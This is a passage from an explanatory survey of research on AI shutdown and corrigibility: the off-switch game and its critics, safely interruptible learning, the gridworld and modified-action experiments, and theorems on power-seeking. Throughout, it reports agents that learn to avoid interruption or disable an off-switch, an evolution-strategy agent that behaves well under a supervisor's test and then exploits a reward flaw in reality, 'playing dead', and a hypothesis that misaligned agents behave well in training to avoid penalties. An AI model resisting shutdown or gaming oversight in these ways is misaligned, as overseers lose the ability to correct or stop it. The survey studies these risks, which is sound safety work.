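Carey also examined a test period that Milli and colleagues had proposed. The robot obeys for a fixed number of steps while checking how well its model predicts the human's choices, and if the predictions are poor, it obeys from then on. Carey's counterexample is a robot whose model treats two different actions as one. The human always picks the better of the two and the robot's predictions are always correct, but after the test period it always performs the worse one. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore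 all shutdown orders after the test period.

Carey argues that a shutdown button should depend on as little of the system as possible, because people want one for cases where other things have gone wrong. This is his answer to the objection that any safeguard fails if someone implements it badly. He proposes a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, that can override the rest of the system even when the reward function and the prior (the robot's starting probabilities) contain large errors. The system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks CIRL could accommodate such a design, but he does not provide one.

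### Private information

The owner of the tree knows everything relevant to the decision, but in practice a capable AI system may know things that its user does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difference in knowledge alone can make avoiding shutdown the AI's best policy, even if the human makes no mistakes and the AI shares her objective exactly.

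In one of their examples, a human asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code that works on only one of the versions. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, for version 1.0, or modern code, for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which it is. Running the code has these values:

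| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she approves. Always asking therefore yields an average of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. All of the gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which is worth 3 but which she would have refused because she could not rule out a crash.

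The obvious solution is for the assistant to tell her which kind of code it has. If it can pass on everything it has observed, always waiting is again an optimal policy. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make all the decisions, even if neither knows the full situation. A robot that knows everything its user knows, including her preferences, therefore never needs to wait.

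Between these extremes, giving the human more information can reduce how often the assistant asks. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best policy is for the assistant always to ask if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, the best policy is for it to run one type of code without asking. The average value rises from 1 to 4/3, because they can now avoid the one disastrous combination and run the code in every other case. If the assistant still asked every time, the average would be only 7/6.

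Extra communication can also make the assistant wait less often. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant always waits, but waits arbitrarily rarely if it can send one more kind of message. They also consider a less sophisticated human, who doesn't ask herself why the assistant is consulting her. Giving her more information can make the joint result worse, so an assistant could have an incentive to keep her less informed.

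Garber and colleagues give two reasons to worry about this, even though the assistant avoids shutdown only where doing so raises the human's own payoff. First, a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about, including, perhaps, whether she was asked. Second, people should understand shutdown incentives whether or not a particular shutdown would be good. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice, and they keep the original game's single round, rational human and free feedback. Later work that extends the game to many steps includes Overman and Bayati's oversight game and Nayebi's proposal in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*.

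### Why the guarantee fails

Russell has presented the off-switch result as a step toward "provably beneficial AI". In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Neth accepts the mathematics but argues that its assumptions are too strong to support a guarantee.

His main example adapts one of Russell's. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Alice approves with probability 0.9 and the hotels she approves are worth 45 on average. If her answer is misleading with probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, which is less than booking once *e* exceeds about 1.2%. Her answer might mislead because the line is noisy, she is lying, or she is deceiving herself.

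The low threshold depends on the assumption that Alice is as likely to be wrong about a hotel worth 90 to her as about one worth 1. If she erred only about hotels worth between -10 and 10 to her, she could get half of those wrong before asking lost its advantage. Hadfield-Menell's error curve, on which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, therefore preserves much more of the robot's incentive to ask. But people can also lie or deceive themselves about important matters, and for any constant error rate, however low, a sufficiently confident robot will stop asking.

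Neth also distinguishes learning the owner's opinion from deferring to it. If the gardening robot's owner errs 45% of the time, waiting for her decision is worth 1.5, less than the 2 from acting. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is also worth 2, because the robot would fell the tree whatever she said. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared their result to a theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Neth points out that deferring gives the robot information but also removes the option to go ahead after a refusal. A robot could therefore ask for the owner's opinion in every case and still disregard it.

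Some agents would not want the information. The theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain to revise their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may turn down free information because it might mislead. Correct revision is also computationally intractable in general, so real systems will have to approximate it. An agent that gives any probability to revising its beliefs wrongly does better to refuse information in at least one situation, though this result shows little about how often such situations come up.

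Neth argues that even if such failures are rare, a single one could be irreversible. He borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that was confident in the plan and slightly doubtful about people's answers might carry it out without asking. Neth adds that misleading signals are common in ordinary life, so anyone who thinks such failures will be extremely rare needs to argue for that.

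Carey's most damaging objection is that the game seems to bring back the problem it was meant to avoid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted robots to be uncertain about the objective because people cannot write down a correct reward function. But if human signals can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, and a correct prior is presumably just as hard to write down. Proofs that rest on strong assumptions give interesting guarantees that may not apply to real systems, as Carey's sign-error example shows. Weaker assumptions cover more systems but guarantee little.

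### Uncertainty as a design principle

None of these objections shows that a robot would be safer if it were certain of its objective. Benavoli and colleagues model a human with limited powers of judgment who sends the robot a list of her preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot estimates her utility function from the list with a standard machine-learning method. In this model, if she is not perfectly rational, the robot leaves its off-switch alone only if it is still uncertain about her utility. Uncertainty is not sufficient, however, because waiting for a sufficiently unreliable human is a bad choice even for an uncertain robot.

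Much of the criticism of the off-switch game has come from the same circle as the game itself. The off-switch paper received funding from the Open Philanthropy Project and the Future of Life Institute, which are both concerned with risks from AI, and from the US National Science Foundation. Wängberg's paper grew out of a workshop in a series connected with MIRI, and MIRI supported Carey's research. Garber and colleagues, who include Russell, belong to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Neth thanks the audience at one of the center's workshops. Benavoli and colleagues, who work at Trinity College Dublin and a Swiss AI institute, are among the few contributors without an obvious tie to a safety-motivated group.

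Making a robot uncertain about what people want can be useful even if it does not guarantee that the robot will defer. If the owner errs 10% of the time, the gardening robot still gains 3 by waiting, whereas a robot that was certain about the tree would gain nothing or lose by waiting. A designer could improve two factors in the model, the owner's error rate and the robot's confidence. People make fewer mistakes when their choice is simple, and a robot with an accurate sense of its own fallibility will ask more often than an overconfident one. Neth himself says that his argument is compatible with the broad idea of having machines learn what people want over time, rather than giving them a fixed reward function.

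Too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a company that sells robots to customers with different tastes, where each robot gets a noisy indication of what its customer wants. The robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Making them more uncertain than that strengthened their incentive to wait but reduced their value to the customer, and their value fell faster when they had more actions to choose from. Asking can also take up the owner's time and attention. At 99% confidence the gardening robot gains only 0.1 by waiting, so if that time and attention are worth more than 0.1 to the owner, the robot does better to cut down the tree without asking.

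## Do ordinary learning algorithms learn to avoid interruption?

The robots in the off-switch game know the rules and work out what they could learn from the human's decision. Most RL agents start without such knowledge and learn only from the rewards they receive. If an operator keeps interrupting an agent during training, the interruptions change its rewards, and it may learn to avoid situations where this happens, even if it has no representation of an operator or a switch.

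*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses a warehouse robot to show how an agent can learn to avoid interruption. (Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong was a co-author of the 2015 *Corrigibility* paper.) The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, because the outdoor work matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the unrewarded step of going out, the average reward for an outdoor box falls to 0.5. That is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the humans intervened only because of the rain and still considered the outdoor work more important. A robot that could reach its own shutdown button might learn to disable it for the same reason.

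### Interruption as a forced action

In the warehouse, the human's intervention changes what happens after the robot goes outside, so the robot learns about the intervention as it would any other feature of the world. Orseau and Armstrong propose that an interruption should instead override the robot's choice of action for a while, so that the motors carry out "go inside" whatever the robot's policy chose. The world then follows the same rules on wet and dry days, and only the robot's behavior differs.

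Their model has a rule for when to interrupt, a policy that the agent follows while interrupted, and a probability θ that the agent obeys the interruption signal. θ must start below 1 and then rise toward 1, because an agent that always stops in the same situation never learns what would happen if it continued.

A learning algorithm is safely interruptible if, for every rule about when to interrupt and every interruption policy, some schedule for θ lets the agent's own policy become as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. The strong version requires the gap between the two policies to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires only the gap's average over time to do so. Either way, the agent should learn the task as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) classifies this as a subproblem of corrigibility. An agent could satisfy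 the definition and still deceive its operators or neglect a broken switch.

In practice, the schedule for θ trades obedience against exploration. One schedule that works in the proofs is θ = 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far and *c* is at most 1. With *c* = 1, the agent still disregards about 7% of stop signals after a million steps. A smaller *c* makes the agent more obedient but slows its exploration wherever operators tend to interrupt. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, also point out that the method needs a slow enough schedule. They suggest moving an interrupted agent into a simulation, where it carries on with its task and appears to keep earning reward.

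### Two update rules

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard RL algorithms. Both keep a table of Q-values, where Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. Suppose the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*. Both algorithms then move the old estimate a fraction α of the way toward a target:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) Q(*s*, *a*) + α × target.

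They differ only in which next action, *a′*, they use to calculate the target. Safe Sarsa is Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version of Sarsa, and γ is the discount factor.

| Algorithm | Target | Which next action *a′* counts |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) | The one with the highest estimate |
| Sarsa | *r* + γ Q(*s′*, *a′*) | The one the agent actually carries out |
| Safe Sarsa | *r* + γ Q(*s′*, *a′*) | One drawn from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption overrides it |

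*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, defines the target policy as the one an algorithm is learning and the behavior policy as the one that generates the data. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning let the two differ, so they can learn from a human demonstrator or a conventional controller. On-policy methods such as Sarsa learn about the policy they are following. An interruption changes the behavior policy. Q-learning treats the resulting data as coming from another controller, while Sarsa treats the interruption as part of what the agent does.

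A version of the two-state example in Orseau and Armstrong's proof shows the effect. In room 1, a robot can stay, which earns 0.9, or cross to room 2, which earns 1. In room 2, it can work, which earns 1, or stand idle, which earns 0. Both actions return it to room 1. The discount factor is 0.5. Without interruptions, crossing and working earns 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Staying for one step and then crossing is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so crossing immediately is better.

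Now an operator forces the robot to stand idle on half of its visits to room 2. Suppose both tables start with the correct values for a world without interruptions, in which working is worth 2 and idling is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The robot crosses and the operator interrupts it. The targets for crossing are

Q-learning: 1 + 0.5 × max(2, 1) = 2

Sarsa: 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

Q-learning keeps its estimate for crossing at 2. Sarsa's estimate falls toward 1.75, below the 1.9 for staying, because half of all crossings end this way. Once the robot prefers to stay, the Sarsa estimates settle at 1.8 for staying and 1.7 for crossing. The Sarsa robot remains in room 1, where nobody interrupts it, and would do so whenever the chance of interruption in room 2 was above 30%. Safe Sarsa almost always uses "work" in the target, because its own policy would have chosen that action, so its estimate for crossing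 converges to 2.

Q-learning is indifferent to interruption because it overestimates what crossing will earn. As long as the interruptions continue, crossing is worth about 1.67, so the Q-learning robot does worse than the Sarsa robot, which gets 1.8. The designer accepts this loss to get a robot that doesn't arrange its work around the operator.

The result also depends on which action the software records. If the operator forces the robot to idle but the software updates the entry for "work", the estimates fall to 1.4 for working and 1.7 for crossing. Q-learning then stays in room 1, as Sarsa does.

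Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible in any finite MDP where the agent can reach every state from every other, under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates. They also modify an idealized agent that no real computer could run, which learns to behave optimally in every deterministic computable environment. The modified agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense. They present it as a counterexample to the concern, which they attribute to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist being shut down.

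### Several learners at once

Interruptions can also change the behavior of agents that nobody interrupts. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the car behind. Each car is rewarded for speed and penalized for following too closely. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore gets more reward by tailgating, and Adam can't slow down safely when it snows. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for a single agent would not prevent this, because Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's.

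The 2016 definition compares the learned policy with the optimal one. That doesn't work here because the best policy for one car depends on what the other car does, and most multi-agent algorithms aren't guaranteed to reach an optimum. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility in terms of single learning steps. Their definition requires that the agents can still try every action in every state again and again as θ rises to 1, and that, for given Q-values, states and actions, the probability of each possible update doesn't depend on θ.

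El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Q-learning agents meet this definition if they observe everyone's actions, but not if they observe only their own. In a game from the paper, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match. Suppose the second agent would always choose 0, but an operator forces it to choose 1 half the time. If the first agent sees both choices, it learns that 0 with 0 gives a reward of 1 and 0 with 1 gives nothing, and the interruptions affect only how often it sees each pair. If it sees only its own choice, it learns that choosing 0 earns 0.5 on average, instead of the 1 it would earn without interruptions, because it cannot tell whether a reward of 0 came from an interruption or from chance.

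Their remedy is to notify every agent whenever an operator interrupts any of them, and to delete those steps before the agents learn from the data. In the game, this leaves only the steps where the second agent chose freely, so choosing 0 earns a reward of 1 again. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that removing interrupted data can itself introduce bias. For example, if operators interrupted only when an action led to a particular state, deleting those steps would make the state look unreachable. The proof rules this out by assuming that the chance of an interruption depends on the current state and action, not on the action's outcome.

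This guarantee applies to each update but not to the final result of learning. Interruptions can still push agents toward some states more than others, and so affect which equilibrium they reach. The proofs also cover only agents that store Q-values in a table. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that a neural network might overfit to the states where interruptions tend to leave the agent.

All four researchers worked at EPFL, and they borrow from the theory of fault-tolerant computing, in which a "Byzantine" component can misbehave in any way. They treat a malicious operator as one such component. Their conclusion mentions concerns about AI progress and the need for more than an off switch, but not catastrophe. The paper is therefore easier to count as mainstream work than most of this literature, although it builds directly on Orseau and Armstrong.

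### The gridworld experiments

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), by a DeepMind team that included Orseau, soon tested the theory on neural networks in a set of small mazes. In each maze, the agent receives a reward, and a hidden score measures how well it does what the designers want. In the off-switch maze, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. The direct route passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends at step 100. A button off that route disables the interruption.

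Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the button adds 4. The agent's average reward is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−100) = −30 if it ignores the button and 50 − 14 = 36 if it uses it. The agent has a large incentive to press the button, but the designers want it to take the direct route and accept the interruptions.

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms that were recent at the time, the on-policy A2C and the off-policy Rainbow, for a million steps each. A2C learned to use the button and Rainbow did not, as the theory predicts. But Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after the team changed its code so that it learned from the action carried out rather than the one it had proposed. They ran each algorithm with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C in particular was often unstable.

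Another maze shows a disadvantage of ignoring interruptions. A flask of whisky lies on the way to some gold, and drinking it makes most of the agent's later moves random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it learned the best policy for an agent that could still follow its own choices. With a Sarsa update instead, Rainbow learned to avoid the flask. Leike and colleagues explained both results by the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning.

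### Modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this explanation fails. They add a rule to an MDP that gives the probabilities of the actions the agent actually carries out, based on its policy and current state. The resulting modified-action MDP can represent interruptions, safety constraints, damaged motors, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act.

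In an ordinary MDP, maximizing total reward, solving the Q-learning equations and solving the Sarsa equations all lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that these three approaches can lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, fully account for the modifications, so they can favor policies that disable a switch or that merely look harmless to an inspector. Q-learning finds the policy that would be best if nothing modified the actions.

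The result for Sarsa depends on which next action is used in the update target. "Virtual Sarsa" draws that action from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does, and learns the same policy as Q-learning. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action actually carried out. It accounts for later modifications but not for a modification of the current action, so it may steer away from interruptions but has no incentive to disguise its policy. Virtual Sarsa ignores interruptions even though it is on-policy, so the on-policy/off-policy distinction can't explain which methods learn to avoid interruption.

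They tested this with a task that has a flawed reward. The agent does a job either in a simulation or in reality. Doing the job properly pays 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw pays 1 more in each case. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, at a cost of 3. Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on this task and on versions of the two mazes:

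| Algorithm | Task with a flawed reward | Disables the off-switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, tries to exploit the flaw, has to abort | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Same as Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Works properly in simulation, exploits the flaw in reality | Yes | No |

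On the task with the flawed reward, each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy earned the most reward by passing the test and then misbehaving. It had no description of the supervisor and found this strategy by comparing the total rewards of different policies. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite earning the least, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. The off-switch result for Virtual Sarsa is less clear because individual runs kept switching between strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed learning rate was the likely cause.

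None of the four algorithms both left the switch alone and avoided the whisky. An algorithm either takes modifications to its actions into account or ignores them, but the designers want it to take the whisky into account and ignore interruptions. They can get both only by choosing, for each kind of modification, whether the software records the action the agent chose or the one it carried out. Even this doesn't work if the modification depends on the whole policy, as it does with the supervisor.

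### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers that build on these results mostly address other questions. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026), from Cranfield University in England, extends modified-action MDPs to drones with incomplete information about nearby traffic. The drone's policy carries a memory from step to step. While a pilot or a safety system overrides the policy, the memory keeps updating on maneuvers the policy did not choose. In simulations, interruptions made collisions more likely after the policy regained control. The best of three redesigned memories cut those collisions by 74%. Safe interruptibility would not prevent this problem, because it concerns what an agent learns during training, and these interruptions came after deployment. The paper's aim is air safety,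 so the theory has at least one ordinary engineering use.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) continues the work on idealized agents with an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its predicted reward falls below a threshold. In robotics, by contrast, researchers commonly train agents to avoid human interventions (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026, *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*).

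The word "interruptibility" now often refers to the stop mechanism itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it to mean operators' ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper when it calls for standard ways to stop agents. Counting citations of that paper would therefore overstate the amount of research on what agents learn from interruptions.

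### Agents that understand their off-switch

Even for simple learners, a forced action represents a temporary override, not a permanent shutdown, because there are no more actions to override once an operator cuts the power. If the software records the shutdown as the end of the episode, the Q-learning target is just the last reward, with nothing added for the future. A Q-learning version of the parcel robot would then learn that complying is worth 1 and jamming the switch is worth 8. Orseau and Armstrong also leave scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m., for later work. An agent should prepare for these, so it needs to take them into account.

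It is also unclear how policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly toward higher reward, respond to interruption. Orseau and Armstrong could not say whether all such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. A2C, one such method, learned to press the button. Langlois and Everitt report that REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, behaves differently from the four algorithms in their main experiments, but leave the explanation to future work. Developers commonly use policy-gradient methods to train language models by reinforcement learning, so the results for Q-learning provide little evidence about those models.

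The main limit of all these results is that they cover how interruptions affect learning, not how an agent might plan around an off-switch it understands. The parcel robot needs no experience of shutdown to work out that it would benefit from jamming the switch. The idealized agent in the 2016 paper does plan ahead, but it plans for a world in which it always carries out the actions it chooses. The paper therefore works as a reply to Omohundro and Bostrom only for agents that leave interruption out of their plans. An agent that included the override in its model of the world could have the same incentive as the parcel robot to disable it.

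## Do most goals favour staying switched on?

The parcel robot's reward function favors jamming the switch, but other reward functions favor shutdown. Bostrom's thesis that staying in operation serves a wide range of goals is therefore partly a claim about how many reward functions favor each outcome, which the power-seeking theorems express as a count.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off or go down a corridor to one of three rooms, where it stays for good. Each state has a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The robot collects a state's reward at every step it spends there, including in the off state. If the discount factor is close to 1, the step in the corridor hardly matters, and the best policy is to go to the end state with the highest reward. The four end states are equally likely to have the highest reward,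 so switching off is best for one in four reward functions. With *n* rooms the share is 1/(*n* + 1), or 1% for 99 rooms.

Staying on is better for more of the reward functions only because the robot can end up in more places if it stays on. Heavy discounting weakens this effect. With a discount factor near 0, only the next step matters, and that step is either the off state or the corridor. Each is better for half of the reward functions.

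### Power and the meaning of "most"

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extended this reasoning to a large class of MDPs. It appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, and its five authors worked at Oregon State, Mississippi State and Berkeley, so by venue and employer it is academic machine learning. But it counts as safety-motivated work, because it examines the hypothesis of Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell that intelligent agents would seek power, and its stated purpose is to understand the risks. Its funders also included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The US National Science Foundation funded it too.

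Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

V\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward that the best policy earns from state *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step, so that power does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1. When rewards are drawn uniformly, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to states with more power than the alternative does.

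These numbers depend on the distribution. If every reward function gave a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for anything else, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore define "most" without relying on a favored distribution. They start from any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, a set they call its orbit. Suppose the rewards for the off state and the three rooms are 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order. Of the 24 possible orders, 6 give the 10 to the off state and 18 give it to a room. A statement such as "staying on is better" holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members support it as contradict it.

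This is a weak majority, because an even split is enough. But it has to hold in every orbit, so it doesn't matter which rewards one starts with. If a distribution treats all states alike, as independent draws do, reassigning the rewards doesn't change it, so the statement holds without the word "most".

The proof takes any reward function that makes the off state strictly best and swaps the rewards of the off state and the first room, which makes the first room best. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favor shutdown cannot outnumber those that favor staying on. The swap works because of a symmetry in the environment. The options at the end of the corridor include a copy of the option of being off, with only the label of the state changed.

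The result holds at every discount factor only if the symmetry covers everything that could happen after each action, a condition that Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. The condition is easier to meet for agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future, because only the states or cycles in which they can settle matter. For any given state, such agents tend to settle elsewhere if they can. They may still pass through most states, as a robot may cross a spot on the floor without staying there. But a robot can't leave the off state, so it can settle elsewhere only by avoiding shutdown altogether.

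Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him and the game ends, while other directions lead to thousands of possible outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favor not going left, although most of them look nothing like the game's usual score. The game also ends in many of the other outcomes, so the theorem applies to postponing shutdown as well as escaping it. If a robot could shut down in one way today or in any of three ways tomorrow, the count would be the same, three to one in favor of waiting.

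The optimal move also does not always lead to the state with more power. In one of their examples, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going northeast leads to a state with a power of 2/3, but north is the best move for only a third of reward functions.

Like the parcel robot's calculation, the proof assumes no instinct to survive. But Turner and colleagues caution that it does not show that a superintelligent agent would seek power. The proof applies to optimal policies in environments that have finitely many states and that the agent observes completely.

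### Agents that are not optimal

An option is useful only to an agent that can find it. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a choice between two states. The first leads to two end states, and half of its actions lead to each. The second leads to three, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of 10 to the power of 10 billion. An optimal agent has more power in the second state, but an agent that learns by trial and error has more power in the first, because it would almost certainly never discover the two rare actions.

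Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (NeurIPS 2022). They considered any procedure that takes adjustable settings, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement of the settings turns every setting that produces A into one that produces B. If *n* rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting, then among the rearrangements of any given setting, at least *n* times as many produce B as produce A. In the corridor example, the off state can swap rewards with any of three rooms, so *n* is 3, which matches the 18 orders that favour staying on and the 6 that favour switching off.

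The theorem does not assume that the agent is rational. A procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6 and switches the robot off only if the number is 1 is retargetable, because five of the six settings keep the robot on. An agent that always picked the outcome with the lowest utility would also be retargetable. A procedure that switches the robot off whatever its settings is not retargetable.

The prediction depends on whether the settings assign rewards to actions or to outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has five actions. Suppose the player dies unless he climbs down a ladder immediately. An agent that compares rewards attached to the five actions picks one of the other four, and dies, under four fifths of the possible arrangements of those rewards. An agent that compares rewards attached to later outcomes climbs down under most arrangements,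 because a living player can reach more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

Turner and Tadepalli argue that better learning algorithms are easier to retarget toward different outcomes. Suppose the game rewards each item the player holds at the end, and there is a key in the first room and a sword several rooms away. If an algorithm explores well enough to find both, swapping their rewards can change which one the trained agent goes for. DQN, a well-known algorithm for Atari games, never leaves the first room, so rewards placed elsewhere can't influence what it learns. Turner and Tadepalli therefore speculate that the tendency to seek power will grow as algorithms improve. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner likewise describes extending the theory from optimal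 policies to learned ones as the next step.

### Goals that fit the training data

Developers do not pick reward functions at random, and they keep training until the agent behaves well. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar, both then at DeepMind, therefore counted only the reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. They call these the training-compatible goal set. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end. A reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end both fit that training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

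Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or do something else. They assume it can't get from there to any state it visited in training. Rearranging rewards among the new states therefore doesn't change how the agent behaves in training. If a reward function is compatible with that training, so is every rearranged version of it, and the swapping argument applies again. If the agent can return often enough to *n* of the new states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible reward functions favor avoiding shutdown.

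In their model, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can collect rewards in other states repeatedly, and they assume that no reward is negative. These two assumptions can matter much more than the number of states. Suppose three rooms are each one step away and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying in a room is then worth ten times the room's reward, so shutdown is best only if its reward is more than ten times that of the best room. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that happens for one reward function in 4,000. If they are drawn uniformly between −1 and 0, shutdown is best for about 86% of reward functions, because it prevents further losses.

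Krakovna and Kramar list assumptions they would like others to relax, including nonnegative rewards, a high discount factor, a complete break between training and the new situation, and the idea that the agent learns a goal at all. The most doubtful may be that the agent learns a random goal from the compatible set, since, as Thorstad objects, what agents learn in training also guides them in unfamiliar situations.

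*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect power-seeking goals that doesn't depend on drawing goals at random. An agent with a misaligned goal might predict that its supervisors would penalize bad behavior, and so behave well during training. The high reward it earned would then reinforce the misaligned goal. If training works this way, power-seeking goals could be more common than counting possible goals suggests. But this is a hypothesis, and the theorems provide no evidence for or against it.

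### Small changes to the environment

An agent that accepts shutdown in tests might meet slightly different conditions in use. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether it would still accept shutdown under those conditions. Gunter did the work in a training program for alignment researchers, with Krakovna as mentor, and Liokumovich was at the University of Toronto.

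Their first result concerns agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. Suppose every policy whose value is within ε of the best shuts down within *N* steps on average. Then, in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy whose value is within ε/2 of the best shuts down within *N* + 1 steps on average, provided that no other state closely resembles shutdown. Two environments are similar if their states give similar rewards and lead to similar states with similar probabilities.

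The result fails without the condition about lookalike states. Gunter and colleagues give a counterexample in which every action that used to switch the agent off instead puts it on standby, where it can try to wake up and has a small chance of success at each step. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the agent stays on standby for about 1,000 steps on average and then carries on. The environment has hardly changed by their measure, but no nearly optimal policy ever reaches a real shutdown. They call this "playing dead", after a similar behavior that researchers have observed in digital organisms.

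The second result covers a fixed policy, such as that of a language model, whether or not it is close to optimal. It limits how fast the probability of shutdown can fall as the environment changes. For small enough changes, the fall is less than the size of the change multiplied by

*k*(1 + *k*) × the number of shutdown states, where *k* = 1/(1 − λ).

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among the states the agent passes through before shutdown. It is close to 1 if the agent takes a long time to shut down. With one shutdown state, the multiplier is 110 when λ is 0.9 and 10,100 when λ is 0.99. When λ is 0.99, a change of size 0.0001 is enough that the bound no longer rules out a fall of any size.

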